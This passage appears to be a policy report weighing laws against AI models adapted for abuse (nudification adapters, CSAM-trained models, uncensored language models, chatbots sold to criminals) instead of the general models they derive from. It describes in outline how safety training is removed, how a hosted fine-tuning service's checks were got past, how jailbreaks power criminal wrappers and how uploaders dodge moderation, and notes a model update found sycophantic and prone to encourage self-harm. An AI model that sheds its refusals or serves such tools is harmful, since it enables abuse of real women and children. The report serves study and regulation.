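# Restricting AI models and products adapted for harm instead of the general models they derive from

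## General AI models, their derivatives and where a restriction can fall

A general AI model is a program trained on a very large and varied collection of text, images or video so that it can do many jobs, such as answering questions, writing code and editing photographs. Companies, researchers and hobbyists then train the model further, alter it or build products around it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on one public hosting site and found large family trees, in which some adapted models descended from other adapted models. A hospital may adapt a model to read clinical notes, while someone else may adapt the same model to make fake nude pictures of real people or sexual images of children.

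The base model is the general model as its developer released it. A derivative is anything people make from it by training it further, editing its weights (the numbers that determine its output) or building it into a product. A legislature that wants to prevent abuse has to decide which of the two to restrict.

Lawmakers are already deciding where restrictions should fall. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute a program produced with the intention of generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes material made by AI. In the United States, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill in June 2026 that would stop states from passing laws aimed at "artificial intelligence model development", such as laws requiring testing before release. The draft would leave states free to regulate how people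 use AI, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. This distinction between development and use is hard to apply to a derivative made for abuse, because making one is itself a kind of model development.

### From the base model to the user

The developer of an imaginary base model that writes text and edits pictures first trains it from scratch, a stage called pretraining. This is the most resource-intensive kind of training, and according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), only a small number of organisations typically carry it out. While the developer still controls everything, it usually adds safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as how to acquire a chemical weapon, an example from *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025).

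A provider's control over adapted versions of its model depends on how it releases the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Customers can still pay for a version trained on their own data, but *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes how the provider hosts that version and charges for each use. The provider can therefore also inspect it or switch it off. But Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's customisation service to train one of its closed models to act on harmful instructions, and got past the checks on both the training data and the output.

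An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, note that people can do this without the original developer's oversight. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that users can disable any filter shipped with the model and train the model to stop refusing requests, and that nobody can monitor users centrally or recall the copies. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to a model it hosted after outside evaluators found the update sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight release, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

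Suppose our imaginary developer publishes the weights. The next person in the chain is the modifier, who usually makes a fine-tune, a copy of the model trained further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The hospital's clinical-notes version is a fine-tune. A modifier can also make an adapter, a small add-on file that changes what the base model produces when the two are loaded together. Adapters cost less to make than fine-tunes, and the most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An illustrator might train one to make the model draw in the illustrator's style.

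Each layer of a model multiplies its input *x* by large tables of weights. A LoRA leaves one such table, *W*, unchanged and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that the output becomes *Wx* + *BAx*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a "rank" (the width of the thin tables) of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, which is less than one per cent of that. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, found that the median rank was 16 among public adapters of seven widely used language models, which had 8,530 adapter repositories between them in late November 2026. For a model with eight billion weights, the median adapter file was 160 mebibytes, roughly a hundredth of the model's size.

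Adapters create two legal complications. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that people can train an adapter on a few pictures with consumer hardware. The person who modifies a model therefore need not be a company or have an address a regulator could write to. And because an adapter does nothing by itself and works properly only with the exact base model its maker trained it on, a statute that refers to "a program that generates images" may not clearly cover it.

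Whoever modifies a model controls the new file, and the developer of the base model has little say in what happens to it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that as models are derived from one another, their licences tend to move from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, and the pages describing them get shorter and rely more on templates. An investigator may therefore find very little written about the purpose of a model several steps removed from the base.

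After a modifier posts a model, repackagers compress it to run on an ordinary laptop and post it again, often in several formats. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that repackagers and modifiers are mostly different people, with no visible coordination between them. Once repackaged copies are up under other accounts, the model can remain available even if someone persuades the modifier to take down the original.

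The host is the site that stores the files and makes them searchable. It can remove its own copy, and it holds useful records: download counts, the base model each uploader declares, and sample images. Mai and colleagues caution that uploaders supply much of this information and can easily falsify it, and that the trail ends when files move to private forums or messaging channels.

An app maker then turns a model into something a person with no technical skill can use. The result is often a wrapper, a product that adds instructions and an interface to an existing model without changing its weights. One example is a homework site that passes pupils' questions to a general model with an instruction to give hints instead of answers. If the app maker runs the product as a service, it can see and block requests, but it also depends on other businesses. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026),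 in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, count eleven kinds of technology behind AI-made intimate images. Besides datasets, models and interfaces, their list includes app stores, search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors. A restriction can fall on any of these last four without restricting a model.

The user comes last and supplies the photograph or the question. If the user runs a downloaded model, nobody else sees what they supply. But the user may not need a derivative. Ding and colleagues discuss nudification tools (apps, sites or models that turn an ordinary picture of a real person into a fake nude or sexual one) alongside general products that people have used for the same purpose. In December 2025, users of the social network X used its general-purpose chatbot, Grok, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. Such pictures are one form of non-consensual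 intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without consent.

### Three ways to specialise a model

People adapt a base model for a harmful purpose by adding something to it, removing its refusals, or packaging it for a harmful market. These methods leave different evidence and differ in how much the derivative contributes to the harm.

**Adding an ability or a likeness.** The modifier trains the model, or an adapter for it, on examples of what it should produce, such as a category of sexual image or the face and body of one woman. The modified model can then produce something that the base model could not produce or produced poorly. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically costs less than one per cent of the original training, so the barrier is low. If an investigator can recover the training set, the modifier's choice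 of pictures is the best evidence of purpose. Tens of thousands of these image derivatives are in circulation.

**Removing refusals.** An uncensored model is a derivative from which someone has deliberately removed the effect of safety training. An uncensored copy of our imaginary model would try to answer the chemical-weapon question. Removing refusals teaches the model no chemistry, so its answer would rely on what it had already learned. Intent is also harder to infer here, because a model may have stopped refusing by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that further training can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. Deliberately uncensored models are also dual use, meaning that they have both lawful and harmful uses. 10a Labs found people building general chatbots and document-processing software on uncensored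 models, as well as hacking tools.

An app maker can adapt a model through packaging, which means leaving the weights unchanged and adding only instructions, connected software, an interface and a sales pitch. Some of the applications that 10a Labs examined were malware generators whose makers had taken an existing uncensored model and supplied the malicious part entirely through packaging. A technical examination of the model would not reveal the evidence, which is in the product and its advertising.

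As the malware generators show, one product can combine these methods. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) ranks customisation by how deeply it changes a model, from written instructions, through attached documents and fine-tuning, to training a new, smaller model to imitate the old one. That scale is sensible for deciding how much documentation a business owes, but it is a poor guide to danger, since a nudification service may need only the shallowest changes while the hospital's fine-tune ranks near the top. Mai and colleagues add a harder case, in which someone pairs a general picture-editing model with an adapter that reproduces one person's appearance, and the pair can be an abuse generator even though neither part is one by itself.

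### The proposal and the doubt about it

The proposal would make it unlawful to build, distribute or sell a derivative whose purpose is abuse, and leave general models unrestricted. The strongest argument for it is that the person who made the harmful choice, by selecting the abusive training pictures or writing the advertisement, is a more natural defendant than a developer who released a general tool and tried to make it refuse abusive requests. Qi and colleagues observe that the causal link to the original developer may break when a fine-tuner removes safety mechanisms, provided the original model could not have served the harmful purpose without the fine-tuning.

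A broader rule would also put legitimate uses of general models at risk. Base developers cannot predict every modification, and Williams and colleagues warn that a duty to prevent harmful ones could make developers overly restrictive about what anyone may do with their models. Casper and colleagues count the decentralisation of power and wider research, including independent safety research on models close to the frontier, among the benefits of open weights. Adaptation also supports competition, because a small firm can adapt a model that it could never afford to train. The original developer seldom has the time or specialist knowledge to do this itself. A rule confined to derivatives built for abuse would preserve these benefits, and it would not harm any legitimate trade in CSAM generators because none exists.

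Some supporters of restricting models adapted for harm also want rules for general models. In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) call for liability for intentionally developing or distributing models built to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or to "nudify" pictures of children. They also want developers to disclose whether they filtered CSAM out of their training data, which is a duty on general models. Hacker and Holweg argue that the law should regulate general models because it costs less for one company to do the work than for a thousand downstream businesses to do it. Their argument gets some support from the data behind *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth* (2025), in which 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80 per cent of all fine-tunes.

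The main doubt about restricting only derivatives is that the general model may already have the dangerous ability, since models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, as Casper and colleagues note. A derivative would then carry little marginal risk (the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it), and a ban on derivatives would still let anyone download a general model with the same ability.

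### Purpose tests and capability tests

A law of this kind can use two basic tests to decide what it covers. A purpose test depends on what someone designed, adapted or marketed a model or product to do, while a capability test depends on what it can do, whatever its maker intended. Mai and colleagues find both in recent statutes. The English offence depends on intention, a Texas law of 2025 applies where producing CSAM is the sole intent, and a Tennessee law covers tools designed for that purpose. Minnesota's law instead depends on capability. It forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify an identifiable person. It makes an exception for software that requires substantial individual skill from the user, which presumably covers professional photo editors.

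A purpose test is easiest to apply to a model packaged as a product, because the seller has to tell customers what the product does. It is hardest to apply to a model whose refusals have been removed, because its maker can often truthfully point to lawful users. It is also hard to apply when police seize a computer that holds an image generator but no prompts, pictures or correspondence to show what it was for. Mai and colleagues knew of no prosecution under the new generator offences, in either England and Wales or the United States, that would show how courts handle such a case.

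A capability test avoids the question of motive, but it can also cover general models. Mai and colleagues cite an audit in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put a face onto a nude image, and 70 per cent complied. If a base model can produce the same picture, the test covers it too, and general models lose the freedom they were meant to have under the proposal. Legislators have faced the same choice about what should trigger a restriction before, with firearm parts, spyware and chemicals.

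## Image models adapted to make sexual abuse material

Sexual image models are probably the best-documented harmful derivatives, because for several years people uploaded them openly to public hosting sites, with names, tags and download counts, and because nudification businesses advertise. Models made for CSAM mostly circulate where researchers can't see them, so the figures for those are much less complete.

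### Adapters that reproduce real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) tried to count the publicly downloadable models that generate deepfakes (realistic fake images of identifiable people). They used only metadata, such as each file's name, tags and uploader's description. They did not run any of the models, because that would have meant making deepfakes themselves.

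They began by collecting every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on a hosting site that specialises in image models. There were 34,439 models, 80 per cent of them LoRA adapters, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Uploaders applied the tag broadly. More than 1,000 of the models also carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 2,804 accounts that uploaded the models, one had posted 975 and about half had posted only one. Money does not seem to have been the main motive, since tips for all the models totalled about $1,500.

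Hawkins and colleagues then examined derivatives of two popular families of open-weight image models, both on that site and on a larger, general-purpose one. They excluded rarely downloaded files and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. Just over 2,000 reproduced a real person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. That percentage applies only to this smaller set, but 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models also depicted women. In December 2024, 44 per cent of the adapters uploaded to the specialist site for the newer of the two families were made to imitate real people.

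Hawkins and colleagues estimate that making one takes at least about 20 pictures of the person and 15 minutes on a good consumer computer. They based this on uploaders' descriptions and online tutorials and did not test it themselves.

Hawkins and colleagues judged whether a model was meant for sexual images by looking for what they called red flags: sexual words in the tags or description, a suggestive username, or a subject who performs in pornography. About 5,000 of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and nearly 3,000 were tagged as depicting a pornographic performer, but only 77 were tagged "nude". In the hand-labelled set, about one in eight of the models of real people counted as sexual, mostly because of who the subject was. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders hide what their models are for, which is plausible because the specialist site banned sexual portrayals of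 real people and could have removed a model that was labelled honestly. But a model that a fan made for ordinary portraits of an actress would have much the same metadata.

Metadata also cannot show how people used the 14.9 million downloads, since one person may have tried a model once and deleted it while another made thousands of pictures. It doesn't measure how realistic the results are, and it leaves out models that people keep to themselves or trade privately. So 34,439 is a reasonable count of the public models on one site that imitate real people, allowing for some wrong tags, but not of tools for making NCII. The count would be harder to repeat now because the site has since removed the "Celebrity" tag from some models under pressure from payment companies.

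Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, studied the same specialist site on a larger scale, using records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models that users had posted between November 2022 and December 2024. The site had flagged 33,804 adapters, or 15 per cent of all adapters, as models of real people. This is close to the earlier figure, but the two studies largely counted the same files, so their counts can't be added together. After merging models of the same person and discarding doubtful cases, Wagner and Cetinic counted 16,078 named individuals.

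They also found that the share of images the site rated above its mildest level rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024. That 80 per cent includes images that are neither pornographic nor abusive, because the second-mildest level already covers revealing clothing and violence, and automatic classifiers are more likely to misjudge pictures of women as explicit. Since the site forbids sexual pictures of real people, most of the explicit images presumably show invented people. We can learn a good deal from the trend about what the site's users want from image models, but not how many of them are hurting someone.

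Evidence of actual abuse has to come from the places where people post the results. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from an anonymous message board where users upload a photograph and ask strangers to make a sexual image of the person in it. They identified 24,105 sexual fakes, about a third of them videos. They also followed links to 4,216 models that users had shared. Publishers had openly described 1,451 of these models as sexual, and 864 of those were adapters trained to reproduce one person.

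Nearly all of those 864 adapters depicted female celebrities, yet 56 per cent of the fakes on the board showed people who were not celebrities. The classifier used to identify celebrities was right on only 88 of 100 test images, so the exact split is uncertain, but the mismatch is too large to be an error. Cui and colleagues explain that a user no longer needs an adapter of the victim. A model trained to undress people in general can work from one photograph, and so can some video models. A ban on adapters that imitate real people would therefore do more to protect celebrities than other victims.

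### Models adapted for child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to view CSAM, counted 202 models available on one dark web forum in December 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Some reproduced the likeness of identified abuse victims, child actors or young sports stars, and others produced particular sexual acts. The charity had earlier found a single offender sharing models of 128 victims. Offenders have also trained on abuse images of one woman, whom the charity calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Anyone who has the resulting adapter can make new images of her as a child.

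The 202 models came from one forum, and nobody knows how typical it was. The Internet Watch Foundation cannot see files that offenders keep offline or send through encrypted channels, and it believes the true number of such models is much larger. On the open web, the specialist site in the Hawkins study reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM.

The Internet Watch Foundation's better-known figures count images and videos. According to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the charity received or found 491 reports in 2025 that contained realistic AI-made abuse imagery, and analysts identified 8,029 items in them that were criminal under British law, 14 per cent more than the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Subtracting videos from both years' totals suggests that the number of still images fell from roughly 7,000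 to about 4,600.

The charity acknowledges that these numbers partly reflect where the analysts looked and what the public reported, so the 260-fold rise in videos does not measure how much offenders' production grew. But it thinks the release of several open-weight video models in 2025 contributed to the rise. The numbers may also be too low. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that analysts label an item as AI-made if it contains obvious mistakes or if the victim says it is fake. Better models make fewer mistakes, and the charity says its experts can often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the child in it.

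It is unclear how many of the 8,029 items came from adapted models. Forum posts read by analysts suggest that many did, since offenders still prefer open-weight models. Users warn one another that company-hosted services keep records, and some forums expel people who try to use them. But adapters are becoming less necessary here too. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that some newer models can produce a convincing likeness of a child from one reference picture, with no further training.

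### The market in nudification

People who cannot or do not want to run a model themselves can pay a website to do it. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 such sites. Cui and colleagues call it the first systematic audit. A customer only had to upload a photograph and click, and the cheapest image cost six cents. Besides removing clothes, some sites could show the person in a sexual position.

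Estimates of the market's size vary widely, depending on what researchers include. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites with a combined total of about 40 million unique visitors a month, though someone who visited three of the sites was probably counted three times. The ten largest received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. But *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), from Indicator, an online publication that tracks these services, reports just over 10 million visits to ten of the top nudification sites in October 2025.

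The fivefold gap is most likely because the institute also counted face-swap sites, video generators and picture editors that could turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image, while the other list included only sites that sell that service. The institute believes the market has grown since 2023, when another study found 24 million monthly visitors to 34 services. That may be right, but the institute counted five times as many sites as that study, and Indicator found that traffic to its ten sites had risen by only 4 per cent in six months.

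Most services give away a few images and then sell credits or subscriptions. The institute found typical prices of 10 to 50 cents an image, or $10 to $20 a month. Revenue is much harder to establish. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, by the investigative researcher Lakatos and a co-author, gives what they believe is the first estimate for the whole industry, which is in the millions. *Don't Look at This Photograph*, by Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, describes a prominent service that claims to have generated $2.6 million for its affiliates, who earn a commission for sending it customers. Graphika could not verify this. Commissions reach 50 per cent, according to an article published by the computing association USENIX, and some services also let other people build their own nudification sites on their software.

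These businesses depend on services from ordinary companies. Lakatos inspected the code of 85 sites in 2025 and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Losing such a supplier can force a site to close. Ding and colleagues describe a deepfake pornography site with more than 650,000 users that closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off.

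The Institute for Strategic Dialogue detected the software of Stripe, Square or PayPal on dozens of sites, but it did not check whether the payments worked and saw no sign that the companies knew. On the 28 sites it examined closely, card payments often passed through a cryptocurrency intermediary, which makes it harder for a card company to see what the customer is buying.

Customers find the services fairly easily. A quarter of the visits to the ten largest sites came from search engines, and more than half came from people who entered the address directly. Advertisements brought in under 3 per cent, or 4.4 million visits in three months. Meta's rules forbid such advertisements, yet Indicator found more than 25,000 of them on its platforms in 2025. Indicator's later audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found that Meta had eventually removed 86 per cent of those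 ads. More than half of the 11,000 ads were promoting domains or publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to the company.

### How clearly the purpose shows

A law that restricts tools by their purpose requires evidence of that purpose, and nudification services provide it in their own marketing. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found promotional text about undressing "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends", next to pictures of women's bodies. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) describes advertisements that promised to turn any photo into a pornographic video. Some led to services that did not produce the promised nudes and were probably scams. A purpose test could still cover those sellers because they marketed a tool for abuse, even though a capability test would have no working tool to assess.

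Some promotional articles also include a disclaimer that readers should use only their own pictures or those of people who have agreed. This should not count for much if the same page recommends the tool for undressing women and nothing in the product checks for consent. A product's design can also be evidence of its purpose. An early undressing program worked only on women's bodies because its maker had trained it only on images of women.

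The training set can show that a model that produces CSAM was adapted for that purpose, because nobody has an innocent reason to train an image model on pictures of a known victim's abuse and post the result on an offenders' forum. Proving what the training set contained is difficult. Captions and file names sometimes remain in the finished model, but the Internet Watch Foundation notes that offenders can often remove them.

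Wagner and Cetinic searched the 40,000 most downloaded models on the specialist site for leftover captions. Of the models that still had some, about half contained at least one explicit sexual term, 5.6 per cent contained words that usually denote sexualised drawings of young children, and 2.1 per cent contained the word "rape". This seems to conflict with the finding by Hawkins and colleagues that the site's ban on photorealistic models of minors seemed to work, although the captions may well describe cartoons. In most cases, software had written the captions, using a vocabulary from a website for anime pictures. A prosecutor could fairly use them as evidence of what was in the pictures, which the modifier chose, but they are weaker evidence of what the modifier was thinking.

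Adapters that imitate an adult are the hardest to classify. The name identifies the person but not the intended use, and the example images are usually respectable because the host requires it. Wagner and Cetinic found that many uploaders disguised the person's name by swapping letters for similar-looking symbols, apparently to get past moderation. That suggests they expected moderators to object, but a model can break a site's rules without being meant for pornography.

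Even an openly sexual adapter may be lawful. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on a large freelance site, including custom training of sexually explicit models, a service the paper describes as previously undocumented. More than half of the sellers aimed their work at a subscription platform known for adult content. Some of their customers may be performers who want a model of themselves, or people creating a fictional character.

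### Why a purpose test works best here

These tools do harm as soon as they produce their intended output. A woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her is wronged once the picture exists, and wronged further when he shares it. By contrast, someone who asks an uncensored language model about a weapon still has to obtain materials and build it, and most people who ask never will. Once a court has established what a nudification service is for, it therefore does not have to speculate about what customers might do next.

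A purpose test would also interfere with very little lawful use. Generating CSAM has no lawful use, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) asks the European Union to ban, without exceptions, models fine-tuned to produce it. The charity also sees no positive use for nudification tools. That is slightly too strong, since an adult may want to alter their own picture, but a seller who wanted to serve only that use could check who is in the photograph.

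Sellers would adapt to such a law. A nudification site could rename itself a clothes-changing tool, a product the fashion industry uses, without changing its code. Courts would then have to look beyond the seller's description to things that are harder to change, such as the training data, the default settings, affiliates' advertisements and whether the service refuses obvious abuse.

For adapters that imitate real people, a rule based on consent may make more sense than one based on sexual purpose. The general-purpose host in the Hawkins study already forbids content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Under such a rule, no one has to decide whether "sexy" in a list of tags proves a sexual purpose. As a law, though, it would also apply to a satirist who trains a model on a head of state, so a legislature would need to write exceptions for uses unrelated to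 sex.

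## Language models with safety training removed and chatbots sold to criminals

Someone who wants a language model's help with a crime can download an uncensored model or pay for a chatbot marketed to criminals. The answers usually do harm only if someone acts on them, so the case for restricting these tools depends heavily on how people use them, which is what researchers know least about.

### How many uncensored models there are

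The most detailed count comes from the study that 10a Labs published in September 2026. Its researchers searched a large hosting site for words associated with removing safeguards, in English, Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific modifiers had posted. They found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that each hold the files of a model or dataset). In a single pass, an AI classifier rejected 30 per cent as irrelevant and labelled the rest as 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges of several models and 178 malicious datasets. The models dated from January 2024 to early March 2026.

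No human checked the labels, so the classifier's error rate is unknown. The lack of checking probably matters little for telling copies from originals, since repackagers usually put the compressed format in the filename. It matters more for judging whether an application is malicious, because that takes interpretation.

Each original uncensored model had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies. One modifier's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, and without that modifier the average falls to 1.9. At least 1,055 accounts made uncensored models, and 61 per cent of those accounts posted only one. Repackaging was far more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged models, but three of them produced 52 per cent of the copies, and the largest produced 36 per cent by itself. 10a Labs therefore calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply chain.

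But those three accounts would look quite different to a court. The largest took requests from the public, and uncensored models made up four-fifths of its output. The second chose models by looking for words associated with uncensoring. The third ran a bulk conversion service that had handled more than 26,000 models, 364 of them uncensored. If a law required proof of purpose, there would be some evidence of it in the second case and very little in the third.

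Modifiers posted about 89 original uncensored models a month before a free tool automated the removal of refusals in November 2025, and averaged about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Removing refusals had previously required some knowledge of how language models work internally. The tool accounted for only a little over half of the new models. People made roughly 155 a month by other or unstated methods, which is also well above the earlier rate, so automation explains much of the increase but probably not all of it.

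Modifiers also had more base models to choose from. The share of new uploads built on Chinese base models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has stayed near half since. 10a Labs attributes this to availability, since the same modifiers and repackagers handle both Chinese and Western models. If a country restricted only its own base developers, modifiers would still have plenty of foreign models to use.

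### Why the counts differ

Two earlier studies of the same hosting site reached different totals. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 repositories up to September 2025. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 models in data from two months earlier.

Sokhansanj searched for keywords and kept nearly every language model that matched. Two of the keywords were "roleplay" and "unlock", so the total includes some models for interactive fiction whose makers may never have altered the safety training. It also misses any uncensored model whose description contains none of the keywords.

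*Consiglieres in the Shadow* used a method that can find uncensored language models even when their pages don't mention that they are uncensored. The researchers drew a graph of 17,104 language models and 1,309 datasets, linking each model to the models and data it came from. They labelled a small part of the graph by hand and trained a neural network to infer the remaining labels. For example, a model is probably uncensored if it descends from an uncensored model and its maker trained it further on a dataset of harmful answers. The researchers tested 84 of the models they had flagged and judged all of them to be uncensored. On average, these models answered 69 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 23 per cent for 22 models that the method had labelled as safe.

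However, that study counts any language model without proper safeguards, including models whose developers never added any. The most downloaded "uncensored" model on its list, with about 20 million downloads, is a general base model of this kind. Ten models account for nearly half of the study's downloads, and most of them are also general models. Sokhansanj's narrower collection had 43 million downloads, only slightly more than one popular mainstream model alone. A statute that defined an uncensored model by its lack of safeguards would therefore ban some base models, which the proposal is supposed to leave alone.

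Copies explain most of the remaining gap. Of the 11,598 models, 8,647 were compressed versions of others. Subtracting them leaves about 2,950, not far from the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found some months later. There were therefore probably a few thousand distinct uncensored models in early 2026. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports more than 6,000 models made with one popular editing technique, up from about 600 in 2024, but that figure presumably includes copies.

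It is also hard to tell how many people use the copies. Sokhansanj reports that repositories labelled as compressed received only a tenth of all downloads, but attributes over a fifth of downloads to the account that 10a Labs identified as the largest repackager. The labels must therefore miss many compressed files, so the lower figure is weak evidence that repackaging matters less than its volume implies.

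Sokhansanj also tested how well the modifications worked by putting 50 unsafe requests to 20 uncensored models and five unmodified ones. The uncensored models complied, at least partly, with 80.0 per cent of requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. An earlier preprint gave 74.1 and 18.8 per cent, and 10a Labs quotes the older figure. Some of the requests were unsafe only under Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence. But the gap was just as clear for plainly harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing attack on elderly people, where compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75 per cent. The test did not measure whether the answers would have been useful to a criminal.

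### What people build with them

To find out what the models were for, 10a Labs searched a public code-sharing site for applications that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model, and found 1,643. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software 16 per cent each. The researchers classed 411 (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both lawful and harmful purposes.

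The "explicitly malicious" category behind the 25 per cent figure covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a good deal of legal erotica. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators. The classification had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarised documents counted as ambiguous if it ran on an uncensored model.

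*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reached a much lower figure for the same site. Two security professionals reviewed its 229 applications by hand and found that most had benign purposes. They classed 14 (6 per cent) as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. Some of the difference may be real, because the 10a Labs data run eight months later and cover a period of fast growth. But human reviewers and an AI classifier using different definitions could easily produce a gap this large.

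More importantly, 10a Labs found that most of the malicious tools, like the malware generators described earlier, were ordinary applications whose developers had packaged a model for a malicious purpose without changing it further. One developer had published both a hacking chatbot and a malware generator, both running on a model from the uncensored family that powers 30 per cent of the applications in the study.

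A purpose test could cover those two products but would be hard to apply to the model they were built on, because whoever removed its refusals made the same change for everyone who built on it, including the developer of the malware generator. If the law restricted only the products, the developer of the next malware generator could use the same model and would only need to write new instructions.

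New applications grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the growth began before the automated tool appeared. 10a Labs links the growth to software that lets people install a model with one command. The most used model family leads mainly because it is available in that software by default. This suggests that use depends more on how easy models are to install than on the supply of uncensored models.

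Commercial services mostly sell sexual content. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 52 websites that ran on models without safeguards. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, with some offering both. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users had renamed two freely available uncensored models, which hid their origin. Its more expensive subscriptions, at up to $99.99 a month, also included access to mainstream models. Users had written role-play scenarios for the service that involved child sexual abuse, and when it began removing these scenarios, users found ways around its rules.

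### Chatbots sold to criminals

Sellers began advertising chatbots for cybercrime in 2023. Lin, Liao and colleagues (*Malla*, 2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 14 such services. The first appeared in April 2023, and most of the listings dated from that July and August. Subscriptions cost up to $199 a month. On two ordinary sites where anyone can publish a chatbot, they also found 198 free chatbots that could produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages.

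Many of these products were wrappers around mainstream models. At least four of the 14 services ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI or Anthropic had made four of the five models behind the free chatbots. The products' makers often relied on a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to ignore its safety training. Three of the paid services stopped working when OpenAI retired two older models in January 2024, which suggests that they added very little to the models they ran on.

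But the seller of WormGPT, the best-known service, said that it ran on an older open-weight model, and *Malla* groups it with the services that used fine-tunes. The researchers traced 84 payments to its cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023, worth $28,325 in total. The seller then closed WormGPT, blaming media attention. The payments are good evidence that criminals, or people who wanted to be, would pay for such a service, but weaker evidence that they got anything for their money, because the researchers paid for WormGPT and two other services and never received access.

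Users on underground forums complained of the same treatment from WormGPT and three other sellers. Some products did work, however. The researchers obtained samples of nine services, four of which had consistently good reviews. In tests, some of the nine wrote malicious code that compiled and evaded a large multi-engine virus scanner.

Later sellers have made bigger claims. The security company Trend Micro reviewed a product sold through an ordinary website, whose creator says it runs custom-built models on its own servers and does not depend on outside companies. Google reported in February 2026 that the product relied on jailbroken commercial models and open-source connecting software. 10a Labs found that at least one WormGPT clone likewise used the services of a company selling access to an uncensored model, which that company had commissioned from a hobbyist.

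These sellers have a reason to exaggerate. Customers who learned that a $100 subscription bought only a prompt and access to someone else's model might write their own prompt instead of subscribing. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 32 forum listings that mentioned models without safeguards. In more than a third of them, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for the commercial products.

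A purpose test could cover these sellers whatever their products contain, as it could cover the scam nudification services. But a rule that defined a derivative by changes to a model's weights would miss most of the products that criminals have been able to buy.

### Evidence that the tools lead to crime

Downloads and sales show that people want these tools, but the best available evidence suggests that, up to early 2026, the tools had led to few crimes that would not otherwise have happened.

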